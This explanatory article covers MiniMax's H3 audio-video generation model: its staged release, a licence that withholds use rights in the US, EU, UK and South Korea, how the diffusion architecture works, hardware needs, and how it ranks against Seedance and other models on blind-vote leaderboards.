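# MiniMax's H3 video model and its licence barring use in the US, EU, UK and South Korea

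## What MiniMax released and when

MiniMax H3 is an artificial intelligence model that generates short video clips, with sound, from text, images, video and audio. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, launched it on 31 July 2026. On 3 August it put the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on Hugging Face, a website where AI developers share such files. Anyone could download them for free, but the licence gave people in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea no right to use them. MiniMax continued to sell access to H3 in all four markets through its own servers.

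### The company

Computer-vision researchers from SenseTime, an older Chinese AI firm, founded MiniMax in December 2021. One of the founders, Yan Junjie, runs it. The company has traded on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange since 9 January 2026. Its revenue for 2025 was about $79 million and it had 415 employees, making it small compared with ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the rival Seedance video models.

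MiniMax makes language, speech, music and video models, and it had customers in the West long before H3. Its app Talkie, in which people chat with AI characters, was among the most downloaded free entertainment apps in the United States in 2024. MiniMax released its first text-to-video model in September 2024 under the brand Hailuo, which it uses for its video business. The H3 launch post lists two earlier generations: Hailuo 01, which built the system from the ground up, and Hailuo 02, which improved its efficiency, data and scale. Both ran only on the company's servers. MiniMax had offered language models for free download since January 2025, but H3 was the first of its main video models that outsiders could download. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax for copyright infringement over Hailuo in September 2025, and MiniMax now gives that suit as its reason for excluding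 the United States from H3's licence.

### From launch to download

H3 came out in steps over four days, and the order matters for reading the press coverage.

On Friday 31 July MiniMax announced the model and opened it to paying customers, who could generate clips of up to 15 seconds at up to 2K resolution. It said it planned to open the weights "in the coming days, subject to applicable laws and regulations", but named no country or law. MiniMax said it was opening the model to support the open-source community, make it compatible with a wider range of AI hardware, and serve customers who wanted to build their own versions. *MiniMax发布全模态生成模型H3* (2026), published by the technology desk of the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技) at 13:19 Beijing time that day, reported the plan to open the weights but omitted the legal condition, and referred to Chinese-made chips instead of a wider range of hardware.

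The MiniMax H3 Community License is dated Sunday 2 August, and MiniMax released the weights the next day. At 10:55 that morning, the Shanghai financial news service Yicai (第一财经) reported MiniMax's announcement of the formal open release in *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026). In the evening, the technology outlet Zhidx (智东西) reported that developers could now download the model from Hugging Face, and dated the earlier launch to 31 July, in *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026).

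H3 works in three stages, and on 3 August only the middle one, the generator H3-Base, was available to download. The stage that interprets a user's request and the stage that produces the 2K version ran only on MiniMax's servers. 智东西 also counted 16 chipmakers, platforms and software projects that had adapted their products to H3 in time for the release. They included Huawei and half a dozen other Chinese chip designers, as well as AMD and Intel, which are based in the US, where the licence grants no rights.

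Some accounts confuse H3's launch with its later open release. On the evening of 31 July, the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) reported in *比 Seedance 便宜七成的模型，宣布开源* that a flagship video model was now in everyone's hands, but MiniMax had so far offered outsiders only a paid service and a promise to release the weights. Open Source For You's *MiniMax Releases H3 Multimodal AI Model To Challenge Seedance 2.5* (2026) makes the opposite mistake, dating the launch to 3 August and describing the weights as still a few days away. MiniMax's own list of announcements, *New Releases*, has separate entries for the launch and for "MiniMax H3 Is Now Open Source".

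The three-day gap matters because the licence appeared between the two dates. Journalists writing on 31 July could not have read it or reported its list of countries, so their silence about the ban doesn't show that they overlooked it or thought it minor.

### Open weights, open source and hosted access

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long chain of arithmetic. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in that chain, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. The trained weights are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with those files, the code that reads them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

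Writers disagree about how much freedom the phrase "open weights" implies. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) defines it as requiring the developer to release the parameters publicly and under a permissive licence. H3 does not meet this definition in the United States, where its licence bars use. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese models, instead treats release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that the public can download under a variety of licence terms. H3 is at the downloadable end, though its terms vary by country. The looser usage suits H3 better because it separates whether people can get the weights from whether they may use them.

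"Open source" is an older and stricter term. It comes from software, where it means that the author publishes the human-readable code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the program for any purpose. The standard definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, rules out licences that discriminate against persons or groups. A licence that excludes four large markets does not meet that definition, although MiniMax used the term in its headline. The Chinese press also used the word *kaiyuan* (开源), which can mean either open-source software in the strict sense or any release of model weights. Weights also differ from source code in practice. Users can run a model and train it further with its weights, but the weights do not include the developer's training data, and nobody could rebuild the model from them.

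Instead of releasing a model's weights, a company can sell access to the model through a hosted API (application programming interface), which lets customers' programs send requests to the model on the provider's computers. The customer sends a prompt and perhaps some reference pictures, and the provider generates the clip, returns it and charges for it. MiniMax sold H3 this way from the first day and still does in the countries that the licence excludes.

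Limited computing power is one reason a company might release a video model's weights even though it could charge for every clip. When Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, unveiled its very large language model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity, and it stopped taking new subscribers within three days. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* uses the episode to explain that if outsiders can run a model, their computers handle part of the demand and the model can spread even when its developer is short of capacity.

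### Why the provider loses control

In *Any License Question Ask here!*, a question-and-answer page posted beside the weights on Hugging Face, MiniMax attributes the difference between the two channels to how much control it has over each. On its own servers, it can screen requests for misuse involving minors, apply copyright measures, filter content and adapt to local law. Once the weights are out, users can deploy, modify and redistribute the model independently, and MiniMax cannot hold them to the same standard.

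This description of the technology is correct. If a court ordered MiniMax to stop H3 from drawing a certain cartoon character, an engineer could add a filter to the hosted service, and it would apply to every customer from then on. Copies on other people's disks would be unaffected, because MiniMax can't monitor or control them remotely. People can also change their copies by fine-tuning, which means training a released model further on new data. Fine-tuning can add a skill or a style, but it can also remove a model's built-in limits on making certain material. One of the first people to post under the company's answers had made an uncensored version of LTX 2.3, another video model, and asked whether he was allowed to do the same with H3 and offer the result on a website.

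H3 has been copied so widely that MiniMax has little hope of recalling it. The Zhidx reporter 江 (2026) wrote in *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* that H3 had more than 24 million downloads and more than 300 public derivative models a little over three weeks after its release. One developer or automated system can account for a great many downloads, so the figure is not a count of users. But even a small fraction of those downloads would be far more copies than a company of a few hundred people could trace.

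Loss of control over the weights explains why MiniMax treats files and hosted service differently, but it cannot by itself explain why the licence excludes these four markets. MiniMax has no more control over the weights in Brazil and Japan, where it permits their use, than in France. For its choice of markets, the company cites the Hollywood suit in the US and unsettled rules on AI-generated video in the EU, UK and South Korea.

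### What "barred" means

A licence is a private document in which the owner of a work or piece of software lets others do things with it that the owner could otherwise object to, on stated conditions. It does not have the force of legislation. MiniMax's licence defines the US, EU, UK and South Korea as "Excluded Territories", and its rights apply everywhere else. None of the four governments wrote this exclusion, and it is not part of any sanctions list or export control. A Hugging Face user, Shinku, copied out the definition for other puzzled readers in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*.

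Calling H3 "barred" in Paris thus means that the standard licence grant, which a user in São Paulo gets automatically with the download, does not extend to France. Nothing technical prevents a Parisian from running the weights, but they would be doing so without MiniMax's permission, and MiniMax would have to decide whether to pursue a complaint. Another participant in the Hugging Face discussion remarked that people in the excluded countries can download the files regardless, but that companies will comply because they do not want the risk. That seems a fair guess, since a business with lawyers and investors has to show that it holds the rights to its tools, and a hobbyist seldom does.

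MiniMax can still permit use in the four excluded markets case by case, and it invites organisations there to apply for a formal licence. It says it will review how the applicant plans to deploy the model and may authorise the use if the applicant commits to controls that satisfy local law. Initially, the application form was on a third-party site and required a company name, and one would-be applicant asked what an individual without a company should enter. 江 reported that by early November a team connected with the American chipmaker Nvidia, among others, had built projects on H3 that involved licensing arrangements with MiniMax.

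MiniMax can also change where the licence applies. It describes the present limits as "not yet" rather than "not ever", and has promised to announce any change to the licence openly, but it has set no date. The first question on the question-and-answer page wrongly describes the licence as "currently limited to" the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US, which are the places the licence excludes.

### The "lockout" headline

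Around 7 August, the exclusion was the lead item in *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter on China's AI sector that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), had started the month before. The newsletter's entry in Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists the issue's title as "MiniMax Just Locked Out the West" and its summary of the item as "MiniMax to the West: 'no open-weights for you.'"

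The summary line is more accurate than the title. MiniMax withheld permission to use the weights, but Western customers could still buy H3 by the clip. "The West" is also imprecise, because the licence bars use in South Korea but not in Canada, Switzerland, Norway or Australia, where Colville has readers.

The headline also appeared during a debate over whether Beijing would let Chinese companies keep releasing their models openly. Two weeks before the H3 launch, Xi Jinping had endorsed "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and some newspapers read this as support for open models. Colville doubted that reading. In the newsletter's first issue, ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, he traced the slogan to a 2017 policy document and argued that it was vague enough for the authorities to exclude the most advanced models from open release if they wished. He also cited a Reuters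 report that the leadership had discussed limits on foreign access to some Chinese AI products.

MiniMax attributes the H3 licence's exclusions to American courts and foreign regulators. That explanation fits the details better than reading the licence as an early case of government limits on foreign access to Chinese video models. A government seeking such limits would be unlikely to leave the weights free for use in Japan and Canada, or to let MiniMax sell the full 2K service to Americans.

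## How H3 turns text, images, video and audio into a clip

H3 works in three stages. H3-Context-IR first writes a structured description of the clip the customer wants. H3-Base then generates picture and sound from this description, at 768 pixels on the shorter side, and H3-Regenerate-2K makes a sharper version of the result. Only H3-Base can be downloaded, so people who run it at home have less to work with than customers who pay by the clip.

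Most of what outsiders know about H3 comes from MiniMax's launch post and model card, the documentation published with the weights on Hugging Face. Programmers who adapted H3 to their own software have added file sizes, timings and a few details that MiniMax left out.

### Generating by removing noise

H3-Base is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers, called noise, and turns them into a picture through a series of small corrections. To train it, engineers mix noise into real pictures in random proportions and adjust the network until it can estimate, from the mixture alone, how to change the mixture back into the original picture.

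Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion*, give the usual mathematics. Call the clean picture x₀ and the noise x₁, and let t be the share of noise, from 0 to 1. The mixture is then

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from picture to noise, with velocity x₁ − x₀. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and outputs an estimate v of that velocity. Training reduces the squared error of the estimate. To generate a picture, the software begins with pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step back:

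x_new = x_old − Δ·v

where Δ is the drop in t. Suppose that one pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and a noise value of 1.0. Halfway along, the mixture is 0.6 and the velocity is 0.8, so a step back of 0.5 × 0.8 recovers exactly 0.2.

The network needs several steps because its velocity estimate is imperfect. Each mixture could have come from many pictures, and the best the network can do is output the average velocity over all of them. A single big step from pure noise would therefore produce a blur. After a small step, fewer pictures could have produced the mixture, so the next estimate is more definite. The steps continue until t reaches 0.

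Video works the same way, with x₀ standing for a whole clip. H3-Base generates the soundtrack along with the video, so it produces the sight and sound of a slamming door together.

vLLM's *MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-H3*, a guide to running the model on the open-source serving program vLLM, recommends 50 steps, which means 49 passes through the network. The steps bunch up at the noisy end. A standard formula replaces t with γt / (1 + (γ − 1)t), and the guide sets γ to 12 for video and 3 for audio. At the nominal halfway point, the video is thus still about 92% noise and the audio 75%.

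Many diffusion models run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference between the two estimates so the result follows the prompt more closely. MiniMax trained this effect into the weights it released, which halves the number of passes. It did not release the weights from before this training, although people who want to fine-tune H3 have asked for them.

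### Inputs, outputs and the two checkpoints

MiniMax released H3-Base as two checkpoints. Each has its own 33-billion-parameter generator, and both use the same supporting networks.

| | H3-Base-FL2VA | H3-Base-Ref2VA |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Text alone, or text with a fixed first frame, last frame or both | Text with reference material to imitate, combine or edit |
| Images | Up to 2 | Up to 9 |
| Video clips | None | Up to 3, of 2–15 seconds each and 15 seconds in total |
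| Audio clips | None | Up to 3, with the same time limits, and only alongside an image or video |
| Total files | 2 | 12 |

Either checkpoint produces 4 to 15 seconds of video at 24 frames per second, with stereo sound at 32,000 samples per second. Aspect ratios range from 21:9 (widescreen) to 9:16 (an upright phone), and prompts can run to 7,000 characters. In its model card, MiniMax promises stable speech in 11 languages, including Korean, French, German and Italian, so the company clearly built H3 with some of the excluded markets in mind.

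The free software for running H3 doesn't always support inputs up to these limits. In late November, vLLM still accepted either one image with one audio file, or videos with their own soundtracks, but not the full mixture of 12 files.

### Describing the clip

One of the worked examples in the model card starts with a video of a young man in a pink suit, who stands in a pasture with a black lamb in his arms. The user also supplies a recording of another man's voice and two short lines of dialogue, and wants a five-second clip in which the man with the lamb speaks them. Context-IR turned this into several hundred words under six headings. Much shortened, the description amounts to this:

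- Subjects: the man is Subject 1, the music on his video is Audio 1 and the recorded voice is Audio 2.
- Summary: edit the video so that Subject 1 speaks, reuse the music and imitate the voice.
- What to keep: all of the man, his clothes, the lamb and the framing; part of the music; only the timbre of the voice.
- Action: in warm evening light he says "Follow the wind, live free" and then his other line, smiles and strokes the lamb while the camera moves in.
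- Soundscape: calm speech over continuous music.
- Background score: the original music, played quietly.

Without the instructions about what to keep, the generator could not determine whether to use the voice recording for its words, its tone or its background noise. MiniMax also lets Context-IR fill in details that the user left out, as long as they fit the request.

A text-only request produces a simpler description, with one field each for the shots, the soundscape and the music. A ten-second scene on a starship's bridge still took 2,915 output tokens (the units of text, each a few characters long, that language models process). The lamb example took 5,976, after Context-IR had processed more than 33,000 input tokens.

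MiniMax considers this stage critical to the quality of the result. It advises people who run H3-Base on their own machines to call Context-IR through the API or to build a substitute from its prompt-writing guides.

Grossman and Koenig (2026) tested a substitute of this kind in *VideoGen Model 1*. Their company, VideoGen, had trained H3 further for its own product. They used the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 to rewrite 30 short prompts in two ways. One version only sorted the user's words into H3's three fields, adding stock phrases where the user had not mentioned sound. The other also invented detail, turning a one-line request for a candle advertisement into two shots with lighting, camera moves and a guitar. Two AI models then rated the clips from 1 to 10.

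The invented detail raised one rater's average overall score by 0.63 points and the other's by 0.15, though the 95% interval around the smaller gain included zero. Marks for matching the request rose by 0.97 and 0.50 points, while marks for picture quality stayed almost the same. Expansion cost about two cents a prompt, so home users can cheaply replace at least part of what Context-IR does for plain text requests. The experiment did not include Context-IR itself or any reference files, and working out how a dozen files relate is the harder part of what Context-IR does.

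MiniMax can also filter content at Context-IR. According to the model card, automated moderation checks the text, images and videos that users submit, along with the rewritten prompt, and may block material that looks unlawful, pornographic or infringing. Someone who runs H3-Base with their own prompt writer avoids this check.

### From files to tokens

H3-Base is built around a Transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots and many video generators. Before the Transformer can use text, pictures or sound, they must be converted into a sequence of tokens, which here are lists of numbers that each represent a piece of the material.

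Text goes through Qwen3-VL-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba released for processing text and images together. MiniMax uses it with its original weights. H3 takes the numbers from the model's 50th layer, which represent the meaning of each word in context, rather than a written answer. Reference images and videos go through both Qwen3-VL, which captures what they show, and MiniMax's own visual autoencoder, which captures in more detail what they look like. Sound goes only through an audio autoencoder.

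An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses data into a form called a latent and one that restores the data from it. H3 removes noise only from latents, because doing so on every pixel would take far too much computation.

The visual autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16 and the number of frames by a factor of 4. It replaces the 3,072 colour values in each block of 16 × 16 pixels over four frames with a latent of 24 numbers, 128 times fewer. H3 then groups the latents into 2 × 2 patches, so each visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels over four frames. The audio autoencoder encodes the left and right channels separately, turning each second of each channel into 40 tokens.

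For ten seconds of video at 1344 × 768 pixels and 24 frames per second, this gives roughly:

- 10 × 24 = 240 frames, and 240 ÷ 4 = 60 latent frames
- (1344 ÷ 32) × (768 ÷ 32) = 42 × 24 = 1,008 tokens per latent frame
- 60 × 1,008 = 60,480 visual tokens
- 10 × 40 × 2 = 800 audio tokens

The true count differs somewhat because H3 only makes clips with 17n + 5 frames, and the closest such length to ten seconds is 243 frames. With either count, a full stereo soundtrack adds little more than 1% to the sequence.

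### One network for picture and sound

H3 combines the tokens for the description, the reference material and the unfinished clip and soundtrack into a single sequence. One Transformer with 33 billion parameters processes the whole sequence at every step. In each of the Transformer's blocks, an attention layer compares every token with every other, so the tokens for a moving mouth can influence those for the voice, and vice versa. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. The attention and feed-forward layers use the same parameters for text, picture and sound. Tokens also have a position in time, height and width, which lets the network match a sound to the right moment in the picture.

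H3's main network has 50 blocks, although vLLM's guide gives 52. The documentation for two sets of converted weights, *MiniMax-H3 Stock ComfyUI Quants* and *MiniMax H3 W4A8 for ComfyUI*, gives 50. Converting the weights required going through them block by block, and the second set lists 200 converted weight matrices, four for each of 50 blocks. vLLM's guide also mentions a small "token refiner" that runs separately from the main attention layers, and two extra blocks there would explain its higher count. The match with the 50th layer of Qwen3-VL is a coincidence, since that is a separate network.

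Attention accounts for most of the computation in a long sequence, because full attention compares about N² pairs for N tokens. Doubling both sides of the picture, to 2688 × 1536, quadruples the visual tokens to about 242,000. This multiplies the computation for full attention by about 16, but only quadruples it for the feed-forward layers.

Reference videos also require a lot of computation because their tokens join the sequence. On four of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, vLLM's developers generated an 8.7-second clip without reference videos in 87 seconds. A 15-second clip with two reference videos took 784 seconds, nine times as long for less than twice the footage. Attention took up about three quarters of that processing time.

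To reduce this computation, MiniMax added sparse attention in the last stage of training, which skips many of the comparisons. The downloadable weights include this training, but the released code ran only full attention.

### Redoing the clip at 2K

H3-Regenerate-2K sharpens the 768-pixel clip by running H3's base model again, with that clip and all the original material as input. The usual way to sharpen a generated video is super-resolution, in which a separate network enlarges each frame and fills in plausible detail.

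The difference matters for details such as lettering. If a customer supplies a photograph of a bottle, the small print on its label may become illegible at 768 pixels. H3 still has the photograph as an input, whereas a super-resolution network has only the illegible version and can only guess at the words.

Generating at 2K makes the sequence much longer. MiniMax's 2K has 1,440 pixels on the shorter side, so a 16:9 frame measures 2560 × 1440. Each latent frame then has 3,600 tokens, compared with 1,008 for the 768-pixel clip, and full attention takes nearly 13 times as much work. The 768-pixel clip adds more tokens when it goes back in as context.

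### How MiniMax trained H3

Reusing one model for the 2K stage follows from how MiniMax trained it. In its launch post, MiniMax argues that developers had split generation into too many separate tasks, such as making a video from a photograph, copying a movement or copying a voice, and that this limited how well models could generalise. For H3, it mixed the tasks as early in training as it could. The model learned to make images, video and sound from text, and to edit or imitate reference material. MiniMax treated speech, effects and music all as sound. The training data describe in ordinary language how the reference relates to the target, so copying a camera move and copying a voice become two instances of the same task.

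This approach requires thorough captions. MiniMax built dedicated models to write them. For most pieces of source material, these models go through about 100,000 tokens and reduce the result to about 4,000 on average. Context-IR's long descriptions seem to serve the same function when a customer uses H3, which would explain why MiniMax advises against giving H3-Base a one-line prompt.

MiniMax dropped the architecture of Hailuo 02, its previous video model, because it would have complicated training on such a mixture. Reference material also made the training sequences vary much more in length. The company raised training speed by nearly 30% by separating understanding inputs from generating outputs and tuning the hardware for each. It describes the reference and editing data as entirely "real, natural data", but doesn't identify the datasets or give their size in the launch post or model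 card.

*Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well H3 combines its inputs when no single one is enough. The researchers come from two universities and Tencent, a rival developer. In one kind of task, the model receives a picture that can be interpreted in several ways and a sound that settles which interpretation is right. For example, one of three cups made of different materials falls off a table, and the sound of the crash indicates which one fell.

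Human evaluators judged H3 successful in 41.97% of 517 cases. It did best at continuing a video sensibly (56.00%) and worst at using sound to work out what a picture meant (27.40%). The prompts were designed to leave out what H3 had to infer, so these rates don't apply to ordinary requests where the customer spells out what should happen. But they do qualify MiniMax's claim that H3 handles complex mixtures of media on its own.

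The poor result with sound may have to do with the architecture. Qwen3-VL gives H3-Base an interpretation of every picture, but H3-Base receives sound only as a compressed waveform. Unless Context-IR or the user explains a sound in words, H3-Base has to infer its meaning from the waveform.

### Memory and hardware

At full precision each parameter takes up two bytes, so 33 billion of them need about 66 GB of memory. This is more than any gaming graphics card has, and the supporting networks need additional memory.

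Users can shrink the generator a great deal by leaving out about 13 billion of its parameters. These belong to adaptive layer normalisation (AdaLN) branches, which sit beside the main layers and adjust the network for different noise levels by producing numbers that scale and shift the signals in each block. The numbers depend on the noise level and the type of token, but not on what the clip is about, so software can compute them in advance and store them in a table instead of loading the branches. MiniMax included the branches in the download for people who want to train the model further.

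Without the branches, about 20 billion parameters remain. They take up 40 GB at two bytes each, or about 21 GB at one byte (8-bit precision), including some parts kept at higher precision. ComfyUI's developers, whose free program lets users build image and video workflows from connected boxes, removed the branches for the release and reported that the table caused no loss of quality. Reducing the precision, however, rounds the numbers and can alter the result.

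The file list in ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026) shows where the savings come from. Converted to decimal gigabytes, its figures add up to ComfyUI's totals:

| Part | Full set | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, one checkpoint | 66 GB | 21 GB |
| Qwen3-VL encoder | 52 GB | 16 GB |
| Visual autoencoder | 5 GB | 5 GB |
| Audio autoencoder | 0.6 GB | 0.6 GB |
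| Total | 123.6 GB | 42.5 GB |

These totals cover one checkpoint. Someone who wants both needs a second generator file, for another 66 GB or 21 GB.

The parts don't all have to be on the graphics card at once. ComfyUI can keep weights in the computer's main memory and move them to the card as needed, though this is slower. ComfyUI's developers say H3 will run this way on an RTX 3060, a modest gaming card. In a Hugging Face discussion, *H3-Regenerate-2K open weights?*, one user with 8 GB of memory on the card and 64 GB of main memory called H3 slow but better than any other model available for local use.

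vLLM's guide includes a set-up for two RTX 4090 gaming cards that starts at 1024 × 576 pixels and calls for 384 GB of main memory. At the other extreme, eight B300 chips produce a 15-second clip at 1344 × 768 in about 113 seconds. The guide also covers AMD's chips and a single Huawei Ascend processor, so H3 does not depend on Nvidia hardware.

The number of steps affects generation time as much as the hardware does. Several groups have trained versions of H3 that need only four or eight steps, and one cut the 113 seconds to about 17. A four-step version made ten seconds of 1152 × 640 video with sound in 76 seconds on a single RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Fused Turbo* (2026).

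### What MiniMax has kept closed

In August, MiniMax held back the two hosted stages, which The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* singled out as closed, and the code for sparse attention. It also had not yet published the technical report it had promised "soon" in July. There is no sign that any of the four had appeared by late November.

MiniMax never promised to release Context-IR. It explains in the model card that the stage depends on several hosted models and services, which would make it hard to package as a download. As 智东西 reported in August, Context-IR and Regenerate-2K each have their own API endpoint, so people can run H3-Base on their own computers and pay MiniMax for the stages before and after it.

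The release of Regenerate-2K has been delayed because the system is complex, according to the model card, and the module will follow once it is ready. In early August, AlperKTS asked for a date in the Hugging Face discussion *Minimax H3 2K Upscaler?* and was told it would be released once the technology "becomes stable". AlperKTS also wondered whether it was a separate model, since it is meant to work by feeding a low-resolution clip back into the base model, which people already have. Later that month, the reply in the other Hugging Face discussion was "Still working on it".

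By mid-November, MiniMax's list of announcements had no entry for Regenerate-2K, sparse attention or the technical report. The newest entry was for H3-Image, an open-weight image generator built on H3. MiniMax might not announce a small code release, but on 24 November vLLM's guide still gave instructions for running the standard H3 with full attention, and the only shortcuts it offered came from other developers. Grossman and Koenig's October paper cites only the model card and weights for H3, not a technical report.

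Access to the open part of H3 has become slightly less direct since August. vLLM's guide now describes the Hugging Face page as gated and tells users to request access there before downloading the weights.

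## How H3 performs, and how it compares with ByteDance's Seedance

H3 performs best at editing existing footage. At launch, it led a widely cited blind vote on video editing and came close to the best closed models at generating clips from text or a single image. An Alibaba model has since overtaken it in editing, and testers have found H3 unreliable with sound and physical events that the prompt does not explicitly describe. Most reviewers compare it with Seedance, a family of video models that ByteDance sells only as a service.

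### Editing, borrowed movement and lettering

H3 takes editing instructions in ordinary language. On launch day, 雷峰网 reported that it can swap a person, object or background, composite green-screen footage, change what someone says, relight a scene and continue a clip past its last frame. One developer had H3 add a glowing hand-drawn animation to live footage by describing the path it should take, and the drawing matched the light in the scene. Editors usually do this kind of work by hand in After Effects, Adobe's program for animation and visual effects.

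Users can also take only one quality from a file. A clip of someone dancing can supply just the movement, while a photograph supplies the dancer. A voice recording can supply just its timbre, as in the example of the man with the lamb. According to 智东西, the reference checkpoint can change gestures and lip movements in an existing shot, so a user can give a speaker new lines without filming again.

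Lettering is difficult for video models because every letter has to keep its shape from frame to frame. 雷峰网 considered H3 especially strong at lettering, and named film titles, the text on a product's screen and animated posters as good uses. vLLM's guide lists similar target uses, including moving typography, visual effects and product showcases for advertising and online shops. MiniMax evidently wants customers to get a finished advertisement from H3, whereas earlier models gave them raw material to edit.

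雷峰网 said its praise would hold only if H3 repeated these results in real production work. The first hands-on tests were mixed. 智东西 asked for a 15-second aerial film of a landscape. The snowy mountains, grassland and camera movement looked natural, but a temple looked obviously artificial. For an advertisement linking a milk-tea brand with a video game, H3 produced six shots in a clear order and a consistent style, but it showed the shop assistant handing over the drink twice in a row.

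The software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran H3 on his own computer the day after MiniMax released the weights. His prompt was one line about a rainbow-coloured skunk leaping over a mossy log in a supermarket. The software downloaded about 115 GB of files and took just under 45 minutes to make the clip. Willison found the video impressive, but the soundtrack was garbled noise that resembled speech. He thought this was because his prompt didn't describe the sound. MiniMax's prompting guide explains how to write such a description, and customers of the hosted service can have Context-IR write it for them.

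### How the blind votes work

The rankings that MiniMax's supporters quote come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares the quality, speed and price of AI models. Its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* lists six video benchmarks, with separate ones for making video from text, animating a picture and editing a clip. According to its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, a voter watches two videos that different models made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one.

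The company turns these votes into Elo scores, a system that chess federations use to rate players. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, then on the usual Elo scale it should win this share of their contests:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On 1 August, H3 had 1,130 points in video editing with sound and Seedance 2.0 had 1,035, according to a comparison page by the Hugging Face user baiweiff. With a 95-point lead, H3 should have won about 63% of the votes, or 1/(1 + 10^(−95/400)).

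Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because in the summer of 2026 Artificial Analysis fixed an older model, Seedance 1.5 pro, at exactly 1,000 and scored the others relative to it. Each vote shows only which of two clips someone preferred, even if both were unusable. The scores therefore don't measure how many attempts a customer has to pay for to get a good clip.

### H3's scores in August and since

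In June, before H3 came out, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 shared first place for text-to-video with sound, at 1,211 points. The best model with open weights, LTX-2.3 Fast from the software company Lightricks, had 976, which implies losing about 79% of matchups with either leader. On 1 August H3 stood at 1,242 in the same category and Seedance 2.0 at 1,225, which implies that H3 would win about 52% of votes between the two. H3, which anyone could download two days later, was therefore level with the closed model that had shared the lead in June. This is the best evidence that H3 changed what open-weight video models could do.

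The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reports that in early August H3 ranked first in editing, second in text-to-video and third in image-to-video. By 24 August it had moved up to second in image-to-video with sound. Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed Seedance 2.0 at 1,191, H3 at 1,184 and Google's Gemini Omni Flash at 1,182. The margins of error were 7 to 9 points, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance. H3 also came second when voters judged the clips without sound, 19 points behind Gemini Omni Flash and 9 ahead of Seedance 2.0.

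| Task, with sound | H3 in August | Latest standing |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | First, 1,130 (1 August) | Behind Wan 3.0, which had 1,189 (late August) |
| Text to video | Second, 1,242 (1 August) | First among open-weight models, 1,159 on a new scale (25 November) |
| Image to video | Second, 1,184 (24 August) | First among open-weight models, 1,133 on a new scale (23 November) |

H3 lost its lead in editing within about four weeks. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to video models, reported that Alibaba's Wan 3.0 was in first place by late August, with 1,189 points from 5,225 votes. If H3 still had 1,130 points, voters would have preferred Wan's edits to H3's about 58% of the time.

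The leading image-to-video models were still level in the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* listed an entry matching H3's release month and price with a score of 1,140, followed by FLUX 3 Max and the newer Seedance 2.5, both at 1,138. The margins of error are 15 to 17 points, so a two-point lead is meaningless. Pinggy's *AI video generation* (2026), a buyer's guide from October, reports that Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 took the top of the leaderboard over the summer. That fits the editing result better than the image-to-video result.

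The November scores are lower than the August ones only because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of its benchmarks with new prompts. They are more useful for comparing H3 with other downloadable models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, H3 scored 1,159 and Pika H3 Flex, which the American company Pika released in October, scored 1,124. The best model without H3 in its name, LTX-2.5 Fast, scored 939. The results were similar for animating pictures. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, H3 scored 1,133, Video Rebirth's Hyperflow H3 scored 1,120 and LTX-2.5 Fast scored 912.

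A gap of 220 points means H3 should win about 78% of its contests with LTX-2.5 Fast. It is a fair measure of what developers in the excluded countries give up if they obey the licence but still want to run a model on their own machines.

These open-weight tables leave out closed models. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarises a mid-November ranking of open-weight and closed models, based on Artificial Analysis's scores, in which at least one open-weight model made the top three. The article doesn't name the model, but it was very probably H3, which led both open-weight tables later that month.

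All these scores are for the hosted service, so they may not fully apply to the download. The August table lists H3 at $7.80 a minute, which is the price of its 2K output, and nobody could download the stage that produces it. The autumn and November entries are for H3 at 768 pixels, which is much closer to what H3-Base produces when run locally. Even so, someone who types one line into H3-Base, as Willison did, should expect worse results than the rankings suggest.

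### Two other rankings

H3 started with a similar result on Arena, a separate site that also runs blind votes. 0dev's *MiniMax-H3 Ties for Third in Text-to-Video Arena Benchmark* reports a score of 1,455, three points behind Muse Video and more than 283 ahead of the next open model. In mid-November, the opening summary of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's results, ranked the Chinese models Seedance 2.0, Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 sixth, seventh and eighth among video models, and did not mention H3.

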